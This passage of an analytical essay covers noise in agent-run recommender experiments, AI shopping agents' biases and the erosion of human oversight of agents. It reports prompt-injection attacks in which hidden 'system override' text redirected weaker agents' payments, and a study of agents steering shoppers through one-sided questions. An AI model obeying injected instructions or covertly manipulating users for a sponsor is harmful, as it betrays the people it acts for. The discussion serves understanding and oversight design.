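The simplest remedy for noise is to repeat each run. Averaging four runs halves the noise but quadruples the training compute. Repeating only the runs that pass takes less compute. The table below uses the earlier assumptions about noise, with a fresh baseline, but now 10 of the 100 changes produce a true gain of twice the threshold and the other 90 are useless.

| Rule | Candidate runs | Useless changes kept | Real improvements kept | Share of kept changes that are useless |
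|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 100 | 14.3 | 8.4 | 63% |
| One run, double the threshold | 100 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 29% |
| One run, triple the threshold | 100 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 7% |
| Repeat each winner; it must pass twice | 123 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 24% |
| Average of four runs | 400 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 17% |

Repeating the winners is clearly the best trade-off here. It takes 23 extra runs, removes five sixths of the false gains, and loses about one in six real improvements.

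Detecting small gains takes many more repeats. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a one-point improvement takes eight runs of each agent when scores vary by 0.7 points between runs, or 17 under the strictest standard of evidence it considers. Meta's campaign used about 360,000 hours of processor time with one run per candidate, and four runs per candidate would have taken more than a million. The fresh copies of the baseline made up 155 of the campaign's 1,252 completed runs, or 12%, which seems a reasonable share for avoiding an inflated baseline.

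Remeasuring a baseline can also inflate the count of improvements. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports seven improvements from 93 experiments on training a small language model, but one of the seven was a recalibration of the starting model's score to allow for noise.

**Fresh test data** counters overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues set aside 20% of their labelled data, half to guide the search and half to choose the final model, and hid the answers from the agents. In 30 machine-learning competitions, the agents' average percentile rank rose from 71.8 after a day to 76.0 after three days. Without the hidden, fixed evaluation, it stayed at about 57. Setting data aside leaves the models less to learn from. Recommenders collect new data every day, so this should be an easy remedy for them, as long as the baseline and the candidate are both scored on the same new data.

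**The Ladder** limits what an agent can learn from the test. Blum and Hardt (2015) designed it for competitions in which people repeatedly submit models and see their scores. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the competitor's previous best by a sufficient margin. Bertran and colleagues used a stricter version that revealed only whether each model was a new best, and the agents did at least as well as with full scores.

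However, the Ladder's guarantees need a lot of data. With 5,000 test examples and up to 50 submissions, Bertran and colleagues' general formula guarantees the accuracy of the first accepted model to within about 2.4 percentage points, and the seventh to within 4.7 points. Most recommender gains are far smaller than these margins. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data needed also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. Several agents that pool their results may be much like one competitor with several accounts. The Ladder also does not correct for lucky training runs.

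**False-discovery control** limits the expected share of accepted changes that are useless, which the last column of the table shows. The Bonferroni correction is stricter. It limits the chance of accepting even one useless change by dividing the permitted error among all the planned comparisons. Without either correction, if all 100 changes that Kuaishou's AgentX tested live had been useless, two or three would still have looked like significant improvements under the common 5% standard.

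Such controls also reject good changes. In Sun and colleagues' experiment with 2,000 test examples, a Bonferroni-style rule accepted no false improvements, but the final gain fell from 7.04 points to 2.35. Their own method, which divides the permitted error differently and tells the agent only which change won, also accepted no false improvements and gained 7.02 points. This result comes from one classification task, and they have not yet extended the method to secondary metrics such as safety and cost. *ScienceClaw* (2026) calculates that its guard against noise would cut a useful change's chance of acceptance from 65% to 25% in one example.

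The value of a strict rule depends on the size of the real effects. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) tested this on 40 simulated investment strategies, five of them good. When the good strategies were only slightly better than the rest, a search without a strict check picked a bad one in 24% to 59% of the cases where it picked anything. When they were much better, the search rarely erred without the check, and adding it only caused good strategies to be missed. Mature recommenders are mostly in the first situation, where the differences are small.

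A company doesn't need the same standard of evidence at every step. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a search that accepts a useless change about 28% of the time, but bases every published claim on separate tasks and repeated runs. This is sensible when a false acceptance wastes only computing time. A change to the baseline deserves more caution because every later experiment depends on it. AutoLR's developers now recommend repeating a run before any KEEP, and never issuing a KEEP when the system has not measured the noise, though they have not tested these safeguards.

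Checking a whole campaign takes much less compute than checking each step, because the total gain should be large compared with the noise. Meta's total offline gain was about 45 times its margin for a single change. Training the original and final versions three times each and comparing them on new data would add six runs to the campaign's 1,252.

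## Agents that choose and buy on a user's behalf

A shopping agent acts, at least nominally, for the customer, unlike the agents at YouTube, Meta and Kuaishou, which act for the company that runs the recommender. Amazon's "Buy for Me" completes purchases from outside merchants on request, and Meta's Muse can research products and buy them with the user's approval, according to *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026).

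An agent can act on a ranked list that a person might have ignored, so a flaw in the ranking can lead to a purchase before anyone has looked at the alternatives. The usual measurements, such as page views, also lose their meaning, because the number of product pages an agent opens does not indicate how interested it is. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Spotify, argues that recommenders for agents should instead aim to complete the user's task within the limits the user set.

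### Levels of autonomy

The capability scale by Lin and colleagues is useful for describing what such agents can do. The table shows how it applies to a request for a bread machine.

| Level | Type of recommender | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Passive ranker | Orders the shop's bread machines by past behaviour |
| 1 | Conversational | Answers questions about them in a chat |
| 2 | Retrieval-augmented | Looks up reviews and the shopper's history first |
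| 3 | Tool-using | Chooses among search, price filters and rankers |
| 4 | Single planner | Splits the task into steps and corrects its own mistakes |
| 5 | Several coordinated agents | One agent searches, another checks specifications, a third criticises the choice |
| 6 | Society of agents | Hypothetical |

Level 4 accounts for more than 40% of the papers in the survey. Level 5's share rose from 22.2% in 2024 to 28.6% in early 2026.

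The scale does not measure authority to spend money, so a simple level-3 assistant with a stored credit card can do more financial harm than a level-5 system that only returns a shortlist.

How much authority an agent should have depends on the purchase. Abdollahpouri and colleagues propose three tests: whether the user can state the preference in advance, whether a machine can check the result, and how serious a mistake would be. Reordering the usual printer paper passes all three, choosing a family health-insurance plan falls somewhere in between, and planning a honeymoon fails all three. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, makes a simpler distinction. People buy a laptop for the result, so someone else can buy it for them, but they watch a film for the experience, so they have to watch it themselves.

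Both papers leave entertainment choices mainly to people, which is only partly convincing. A video feed that automatically plays its top video already chooses for viewers, who tolerate this because they can swipe past a bad choice. Delegating a choice can therefore work even when the user's preferences are vague, if a mistake matters little.

### One delegated purchase

Suppose a woman tells an agent, "Buy me a reliable bread machine for under $150."

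| Step | The agent's discretion | When she could object |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Whether "reliable" means a high rating, a long warranty or few returns | If the agent shows its criteria before searching |
| Inferred preferences | Whether last month's gluten-free flour was for her or for a guest | If the agent lists its guesses |
| Search | Which shops to search and how many results to read | If the agent reports where it looked |
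| Comparison | How much extra noise is worth a $20 saving | If it shows a shortlist with reasons |
| Choice | Which of several nearly equal machines to buy | When it asks for approval |
| Payment | Which seller, delivery option and extras to pay for | At approval, or later by returning the machine |

The first step matters most because mistakes there carry over into later steps. Sun calls the agent's version of the goal a proxy. A wish for a light laptop with a long battery life might become "under 1.2 kg, at least 16 hours, brands A, B or C". The agent can then satisfy every condition and still buy a laptop the user finds ugly. Asking the user more questions helps, but many people don't know what they want until they see options.

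A very specific search request also reveals a lot about the customer to the shop, and Sun expects platforms to try to work out the rest.

When an agent asks for approval, it usually shows the user only one product and its price. For example, a woman buying a machine can see that it costs $139, but not that the agent rejected a quieter one because it misread a detail about flour.

### Position, badges and ratings

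Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shopping site to measure what influences an agent's choice. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges, and recorded 3,756 to 3,953 choices by each of three models. Because the changes were random, differences in how often an agent chose a product reflect those changes rather than the product's hidden quality.

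They fitted a standard choice model, in which each product has a utility *U* and

probability of choosing product *i* = exp(*U*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*U*ⱼ)

A badge that adds *b* to a product's utility multiplies the product's odds of being chosen by exp(*b*). For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge had a *b* of 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.9. The table shows the effects on a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The price row follows from the published coefficients.

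| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

The directions of these effects are sensible, but their sizes are harder to defend. A seller with the Overall Pick badge, which the platform awards, could charge 92% more without losing sales when the shopping agent is Claude Sonnet 4, 65% more when it is GPT-4.1, and 138% more when it is Gemini.

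Position also had large effects. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only a 17% increase with Gemini. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the bias, which persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

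The agents also concentrated their purchases on a few products and ignored others entirely. A new version of a model could drastically change which products it bought, so a brand might suddenly lose much of its demand from agents without having changed anything itself. Sellers can respond by revising their product descriptions. When a language model rewrote one product's description, the product's share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised the product's share by 23.6 points.

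There is some evidence on newer models. In a poster on the same project, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues feature Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and describe effects in the same directions, but give no sizes. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared five models with field data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents searched more than people did and were less deterred from inspecting low-ranked products. Unlike people, they tended to skip the middle of the list. Position affected their final choices mainly when they ran with little reasoning effort, and more effort reduced the disadvantage of products in the middle. A provider that limits reasoning to save money may therefore give its users an agent whose choices depend more on position.

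### The first offer wins

Agents may also have to deal with other agents. Microsoft's simulated market, which Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) describe in *Magentic Marketplace*, has agents for up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves a certain dish and has live music. It searches, exchanges messages with the restaurants' agents, receives offers and pays. The customer's gain is

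utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If a meal is worth $24 to a customer, a suitable offer at $13 gives a gain of $11, and one at $10 gives $14. A $10 meal without the live music gives a loss of $10.

When the simulation supplied the three best matches, the better models came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. They did worse with an ordinary search, and returning more results usually reduced the gain further. Raising the number of results from three to 100 cut it by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

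Part of the problem was that agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. In one setting, even the least biased model, GPT-4.1, chose the first offer 4.5 times as often as the third. A business selling to such agents would gain more from responding faster than from improving its product.

The order of search results, by contrast, had little effect on the strongest models. This seems to conflict with the findings from the mock shopping site, but agents there picked from a page of products, while the Microsoft agents could question several businesses before paying. The bias toward early offers should be easier to fix than most, because software could hold back all offers until a deadline and then shuffle them.

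### What a sales phrase is worth

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured sellers' influence in money. They showed a model two matched products, added a sales phrase to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The extra price at that point is what the phrase is worth. They ran 113,472 trials, swapping the order of the products and the one that carried the phrase. These are the results for headphones:

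| Phrase | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" | 12.9% | 1.8% | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts" | 19.8% | 1.6% | 4.0% | 14.0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" (the rival: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it") | 22.3% | 7.6% | 9.3% | 0% |
| "Only a few left in stock" | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% | 0% |

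The third phrase states the same fact as the phrase it was compared with, so GPT-4o would recommend paying 22% more for better wording. The first two phrases are informative if true, so some response to them is reasonable. Claude Sonnet's figures are low partly because it reacts strongly to price. It still favoured expert-endorsed products when prices were equal.

GPT-4o is an old model, and a forced choice between two products is very different from real shopping. Even so, because the models differed, test results for one agent may not apply to another.

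### Who the agent works for

The shopper wants the best product for the money, while the seller wants a sale. The platform may earn commission only on products it hosts, which gives it a reason to keep the agent away from cheaper shops. The agent's provider has to cover its computing costs, and advertising is an obvious way to do so.

The platform and the agent's provider are often the same company. *AI Agents Want to Shop for You*, from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, compares a retailer's own agent to rented bowling shoes: it works well in the retailer's store, but the customer doesn't own it, and the retailer has an incentive to design it for the retailer's benefit. A "bring-your-own" agent is less subject to the retailer's influence, though its provider may have deals of its own.

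A sponsor can influence a purchase through the questions an agent asks, without changing how it ranks products. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) separated the model that questions a simulated shopper from the one that recommends a product, and told only the questioning model which product had a sponsor. For example, a shopper may be choosing between a comfortable pair of headphones and a pair that is stronger on the attribute she cares about most. If the agent asks only "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?", she may honestly answer "comfort" and get the comfortable pair, because the agent never mentioned that attribute.

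Neutral questions led to the sponsored product in 40% of 40 test cases. That figure did not change when the questioning model was told that the platform would benefit from a particular sale but that it should stay helpful. It rose to 70% when the model was told to leave out the rival product's main strength. The lack of change in the first case is reassuring, and the increase in the second required an explicit instruction that Li does not claim any company gives. But an auditor who looked only at the final recommendation could miss such an instruction. A language model used to judge 20 of these conversations rated every recommendation as consistent with the shopper's answers, including five that were clearly worse for her. When asked separately, it identified the questions as one-sided.

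Experiments with people show how far a company could steer users' choices if it wanted to. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly marked a fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from it. Readers choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
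|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did not differ significantly. Sponsorships were assigned at random, so the promoted books were no worse on average, and the readers who chose them may have been happy with them. A real sponsor, however, would pay most to promote whatever earned it the most. These readers also made the choice themselves, whereas an agent with authority to buy can do so without persuading anyone.

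### Labels, limits and confirmation

Disclosure had no statistically significant effect on people in this experiment, though the rate fell from 61.2% to 55.5%. But a "Sponsored" tag lowered agents' chance of choosing a product by about a tenth to a fifth, which gives platforms a reason to sell influence in some less visible form. A label on the product also wouldn't reveal that a sponsor had influenced the questions.

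**Spending limits** prevent the worst losses and are worth setting for any agent with a credit card, but the agent can still choose badly below the limit. Every purchase in Li's experiment stayed within budget, including those that the loaded questions changed. If GPT-4o will pay 12.9% more for a product with a best-seller claim, the price of a $130 product can rise to almost $147 without exceeding a $150 limit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds cryptographically signed "mandates" for purchases by agents, which can help prove what the user authorised but not that the agent chose well.

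**Confirmation** should catch a purchase the user doesn't want at all, but it is much less likely to catch one that is merely worse than the alternatives. In Guo and colleagues' model, for example, a shopper approves the agent's choice whenever it is worth at least its price. Salvi and colleagues tested something similar to a confirmation step by offering each reader a dollar in place of the chosen book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between those whom the chatbot had persuaded and the rest. After learning about the sponsorship, only about 5% of those in the persuasion groups, on net, switched from the book to the dollar.

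Showing the runner-up along with the agent's choice gives the user a basis for objecting, but it also brings back the distortions of human comparison. Guo and colleagues show how an accurate shortlist can leave someone worse off. In an invented example, a woman values a good bread machine at $300 and buys it for $210 because the only alternative is plainly worse. An assistant then adds a middling machine, worth $220 to her and priced at $140, and the good one's price drops to $200. When she sees them side by side, the price difference stands out more than the difference in quality, so she buys the middling one. Her gain falls from $90 to $80, even though the assistant ranked both machines correctly and the better one became cheaper.

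A confirmation screen could reduce this problem by stating the difference in terms of the original request, for example "$60 cheaper, but twice as many buyers report a broken paddle". None of these studies tested such a screen.

### The case for the agent

People shopping for themselves do not set a high standard for agents to meet. Online shops use countdown timers, claims of scarcity and carefully chosen layouts because these work on tired people. An agent can read every review without tiring, compare several shops and remember last year's price. If it chooses the product directly, as in Guo and colleagues' model, it also avoids the distorted comparison that led the woman to the middling machine.

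Some evidence suggests that shopping agents can resist certain marketing tactics and attempts at manipulation. Claims of scarcity were worth at most 2% on the models for which Buecheler and colleagues could measure an effect, and Claude Sonnet avoided products that carried them. The agents on the mock site were less likely to choose sponsored products. In the Microsoft market, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no response to fake awards and reviews, scare stories about competitors, or hidden instructions meant to hijack it. A company could also correct an agent's bias for all its users at once, which is not possible with human shoppers' biases.

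The same market shows the other side. Hidden instructions often redirected all of the weaker models' payments to the dishonest business, and no human diner would obey a paragraph on a menu that claimed to be a system override. Agents have swapped some human weaknesses for new ones, and a seller who finds one that works can use it on every customer with the same agent. Nor were people always easy to steer. In the book experiment, moving sponsored titles up the search results had no significant effect on readers, while a better position greatly increased an agent's chance of choosing a product on the mock site. (Readers choosing a free book may be more careful than someone buying toothpaste after work.)

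On this evidence, a current agent with enough reasoning effort is probably the better shopper for products like batteries and printer paper, where the user can specify the product and a mistake costs little money. The case for using an agent is weaker for purchases that depend on its guesses about the user, because an agent that resists sales tricks can still guess wrong.

Agents that shop better than people may also change prices. In a theoretical model by Guo and colleagues, delegation can make both products more expensive when a platform sells one of high quality and one of middling quality. Human shoppers who give too little weight to quality force the better product's maker to keep its price down, and an agent that gives quality its full weight removes that pressure. When the platform sells a high-quality and a low-quality product, delegation can instead raise both the platform's profit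 and shoppers' total gains. The model assumes that the agent knows exactly how much each shopper will pay for quality.

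## Why human review loses its hold

Most of the systems described so far keep a person in the process. A shopper confirms the agent's purchase, and an engineer looks at the test results before a change reaches everyone. The person's role counts as human oversight only if they can understand what is happening and correct or stop it. Someone could approve every change to a video feed for a year without understanding the changes or being able to intervene.

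### Nine minutes per experiment

If a company's agents run 400 experiments a month on its feed and its engineers have 60 hours a month to review them, each experiment gets nine minutes. These figures are illustrative, but their orders of magnitude come from YouTube and from Tencent, the Chinese internet company. YouTube's agents run around 100 experiments a week, and *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) puts the review needed to keep Tencent's recommendation pipelines running at 40 to 80 hours a month.

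YouTube's engineers ran 1 to 10 experiments a week by hand. At that rate, the same 60 hours would allow 90 minutes to 15 hours for each experiment. The engineers also knew each experiment well because they had built it, and nobody has that knowledge when an agent writes the code.

Suppose a team has 60 hours a month to review 400 experiments, or nine minutes for each. That is enough time to read a ten-line code change and see whether the main metrics went up. Judging a new reward function takes longer, because the reviewer has to work out which videos gain exposure and which viewers lose something they valued. If a proper review takes 90 minutes, the team can review only 40 experiments a month. If eight of the 400 change what the feed rewards and the team picks its 40 at random, it has a 43% chance of missing all eight.

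Reviewing only the changes that are ready to launch could keep the workload manageable. At Kuaishou, 10 of AgentX's 374 ideas got that far, and at ten a month, reviewers would have six hours for each. But hundreds of live tests would still run on viewers without review, and the software would already have chosen which ten changes the reviewers see.

Human review is also falling behind on ordinary code at Meta. Nagappan (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, reports that the average change more than doubled in length in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these increases would roughly triple the code per developer. Agents account for over 80% of the growth, and the share of changes reviewed promptly has fallen.

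### Automation bias

More time helps only if reviewers use it to check. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the software did not flag. An engineer makes the first kind of error by launching a harmful change that an agent recommended, and the second by failing to notice that viewers have lost their sleep sounds, a loss that no guardrail measures.

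In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people check suggestions they believe come from an AI. They asked 2,784 online workers to verify greenhouse gas emissions figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure "according to the AI". The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and modelled the errors on mistakes language models had made. Four of the seven screens that counted towards the results contained an error.

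The workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. I expect a similar pattern in launch review. An engineer will probably notice a metric that has fallen sharply, but may miss that a new loss function favours long videos, because every number on the screen is correct.

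Extra effort also discouraged workers from rejecting the AI's figures. Half of them had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. This half caught fewer errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer (68%, compared with 66% for the rest). A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The workers had no expertise in emissions and little at stake, so engineers reviewing their own product may do better.

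*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

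This suggests that reviewers are most useful when they have information the system lacks. Ao and colleagues give examples from Tencent, where operators sometimes based a decision on an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze that nobody had recorded in the system. A reviewer who only tries to beat the ranker at predicting which video people will finish is unlikely to help. However, the meta-analysis measured average performance, and a company may want a reviewer mainly to stop a rare disaster.

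Human judgement can also introduce new problems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, who gave participants pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in the participants' decisions.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot do the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because having a human involved makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. He proposed that agencies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Green wrote about governments, but his proposal would suit launch review equally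 well.

### Evidence from the system under review

Reviewers often get their evidence from the system they are reviewing. At YouTube, engineers review metrics that the online agent has collected. At Tencent, when a training job fails, a language model reads the logs, diagnoses the failure and proposes a fix. The operator receives this diagnosis on a card in the company's chat app and can approve the fix, reject it or supply another.

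The model reads at most 4 kilobytes from each of two logs. If the real cause lies outside those excerpts, the card may give a plausible but wrong explanation, and the operator would have to open the logs to discover the error. Ao and colleagues write that operators approve specific diagnoses more often than vague ones, but a specific diagnosis can still be wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) also notes that fluent explanations make a language model's output seem more credible.

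According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out from scratch. For example, a card can link to the exact line where the job ran out of memory. Helping people judge an AI's answer is harder when they have already seen it and know that the AI is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) discusses this difficulty alongside two studies of human judges.

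Who reads the card may matter too. Ao and colleagues had the impression that campaign managers treat the model's suggestion as authoritative, while engineers treat it as a hypothesis to edit. They present this as an anecdote from early conversations and a pilot of only 16 runs.

Adding a second reviewer helps less if both read the same summary. If two people each miss 69% of conceptual errors and their mistakes are independent, 48% of the errors would get past both. If the summary misleads both in the same way, that figure could stay near 69%. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestion.

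### The cost of saying no

A reviewer who spots a problem also needs the power to act on it. On Tencent's card, approving the proposed fix takes one click, while supplying a different one means uploading a configuration file. The emissions experiment suggests this extra work will discourage some corrections. As a partial remedy, the design requires the operator to write a fix, rather than approve the model's, when the model's confidence is below 0.4. This works only if the model's confidence is low when its proposed fix is wrong.

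Refusing a launch can be harder still. The engineer proposing a change can point to a gain of 0.05% with a narrow confidence interval, while the reviewer may have only a feeling that the new reward is a bad idea. If the company also judges teams by how quickly they launch, the reviewer will need a strong reason to object.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

According to internal documents obtained by NPR, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments, including those for critical updates to its algorithms (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*). People had previously done almost all of these assessments, and an update could not go out to billions of users until they approved it.

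Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team itself then verifies that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, including ones with new risks, but not by default. The product teams decide when to ask for a manual review.

Meta disputed this account. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said the system applies rules that people wrote in advance, such as rules on deleting data, and refers unresolved issues to people. Meta also told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results. Yet Sherman said the process would initially cover youth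 protection and AI governance, as well as privacy, safety and security.

The two accounts are largely compatible, because they differ mainly over who makes a decision when software applies a written rule. As with the Dutch student grants, much of the discretion moves to the people who write the rules. Some also moves to the product team, which is more worrying. A team that changes a reward to favour longer sessions might describe the change on the questionnaire as a "ranking improvement", and a rule about teenagers' screen time would then never apply. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

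Meta later cut more than 100 jobs in its risk team, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), which cites the New York Times. AI would review low-risk updates, and people would audit them later and continue to review high or novel risks. In March 2026, Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* that AI does a first pass in most cases and experts check its accuracy. Protti wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

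Meta has good reasons for this change. It conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, and Protti says experts often spent hours on standard forms before a review could start. The new system can also flag a problem while engineers are still writing the code, when it is easier to fix. But Protti gives no error rates and does not say how often experts overturn the first pass.

Later audits are also a weak defence against rare mistakes. Suppose software settles 27,000 reviews a year, 27 of its decisions are seriously wrong, and people audit a random 5%. On average, the auditors would see only one or two of the 27, probably after the products had launched.

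### How approval rules loosen

Meta's managers decided to automate, but other organisations may reach a similar point without deciding to. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, call this "authority creep". An organisation introduces an agent to support human decisions, then gradually relaxes the rules on human confirmation until the agent has the authority of a high-risk system but is still governed as a cautious pilot. They quote Saxena's account of what happens in financial services: "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all".

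For a video feed, the steps might look like this invented example:

| Month | New rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An engineer approves every live test | The agent is new |
| 4 | Tests on under 1% of viewers need no approval | Engineers have approved 200 tests in a row |
| 7 | The limit rises to 5% | Tests wait in a queue every weekend |
| 10 | Successful changes launch unless someone objects within a day | Launch review has become a bottleneck |

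Each step is reasonable, but by month 10 the agent can change everyone's feed without approval, which nobody ever proposed.

The 200 approvals in month 4 are weaker evidence than they seem. If reviewers catch every bad change, then after 200 approvals without a refusal we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the agent's changes are bad. If reviewers catch only 31% of bad changes, the rate could be nearly 5%. A long run of approvals may mean that the agent is good or that the reviewers have stopped checking, and the company might relax the rule in either case.

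The documented cases at technology companies look more deliberate than what Saxena describes in finance. Meta uses software that scores each code change for risk and can approve the safer ones by itself. Nagappan reports that the company relaxed the cut-off from the 25th to the 50th percentile of risk, which raised the approval rate to 60%. Programmers later reversed the changes the software approved a third as often as others, and those changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

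Those figures are encouraging, but the software handles only changes it has already rated low-risk, which would probably have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. Comparing changes just above and just below the cut-off would be a fairer test. The cut-off is also a percentile, so if Meta keeps recalculating it, half of all changes will fall below it even if the average change becomes riskier.

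Ao and colleagues write that a future version of Tencent's system might approve more fixes automatically, but they rule out removing the human card entirely. People could still end up seeing only one fix in a hundred. Joshi and colleagues propose making the threshold part of a formal policy, so that a higher authority has to approve any increase. Someone would then have to take responsibility for each increase, but could still approve ten small ones without considering their combined effect.

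### Overseeing a stream of small actions

Reviewers can have enough time, good evidence and the power to refuse, and still miss a problem that only shows across many decisions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a clash with an earlier commitment. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares about supervising students and would object to this pattern, but no single declined meeting reveals it.

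Suppose an agent manages meetings for students. There would be little point in having the agent if a reviewer checked its every action, but a reviewer who checked only the weekly pattern would notice mistakes after the students had missed their meetings.

In recommenders, too, small losses can add up even when reviewers correctly approve each change. Suppose an audio app allows any single change to reduce podcast listening by up to 1%, and each of 20 successive changes reduces it by 0.5%. Every change meets the rule, but together they reduce podcast listening by about 9.5%.

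Baum and colleagues argue that people should do more of their oversight before the agent acts. They draw on Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which divides a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the results. As automation increases, monitoring gets harder, and planning and learning become more important. In what they call anticipatory oversight, a person writes a "normative agenda" for the agent, later inspects the pattern of its actions, and revises the agenda. The agenda has four kinds of content, which I have applied here to a video feed:

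| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Increase long-term satisfaction, even at some cost to viewing time |
| Authorisation boundaries | The agent may change the architecture but not the reward function |
| Considerations | Small groups of viewers matter, including people who use videos to fall asleep |
| Escalation triggers | Stop and ask if any type of content has lost 3% of its viewing since the last inspection |

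A similar 3% trigger in the audio app would stop the decline in podcasts after the seventh change. The trigger works because someone decided in advance that the total mattered, so no reviewer has to notice the pattern.

The considerations are harder to apply. Baum and colleagues include them because no list of rules can anticipate every case, and a reason that usually applies may not apply in unusual ones. But if a language model has to decide how much sleepers matter compared with everyone else, it regains some of the discretion that the agenda was supposed to limit. Baum and colleagues accept that an agenda is only a statement of intent unless some mechanism makes the agent follow it. If a high-risk agent has no such mechanism, they think the organisation should postpone using it.

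The paper discusses the objection that an agenda could become "oversight theatre", with well-kept documents and regular inspections that change nothing. It says its requirements would make this easier to identify but would not prevent it. Inspection also takes regular attention, and a supervisor without good tools or enough time will not keep it up.

A more serious limitation for large platforms is that the account covers only one person supervising one or more agents, and leaves out shared oversight and supervision by an institution. At a company the size of YouTube or Meta, the advertising, safety and recommendation teams may want different agendas for the same feed, and someone would have to settle the conflict before the agent started work. Baum and colleagues make a philosophical argument and do not test their proposal on a working system.

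### When review works

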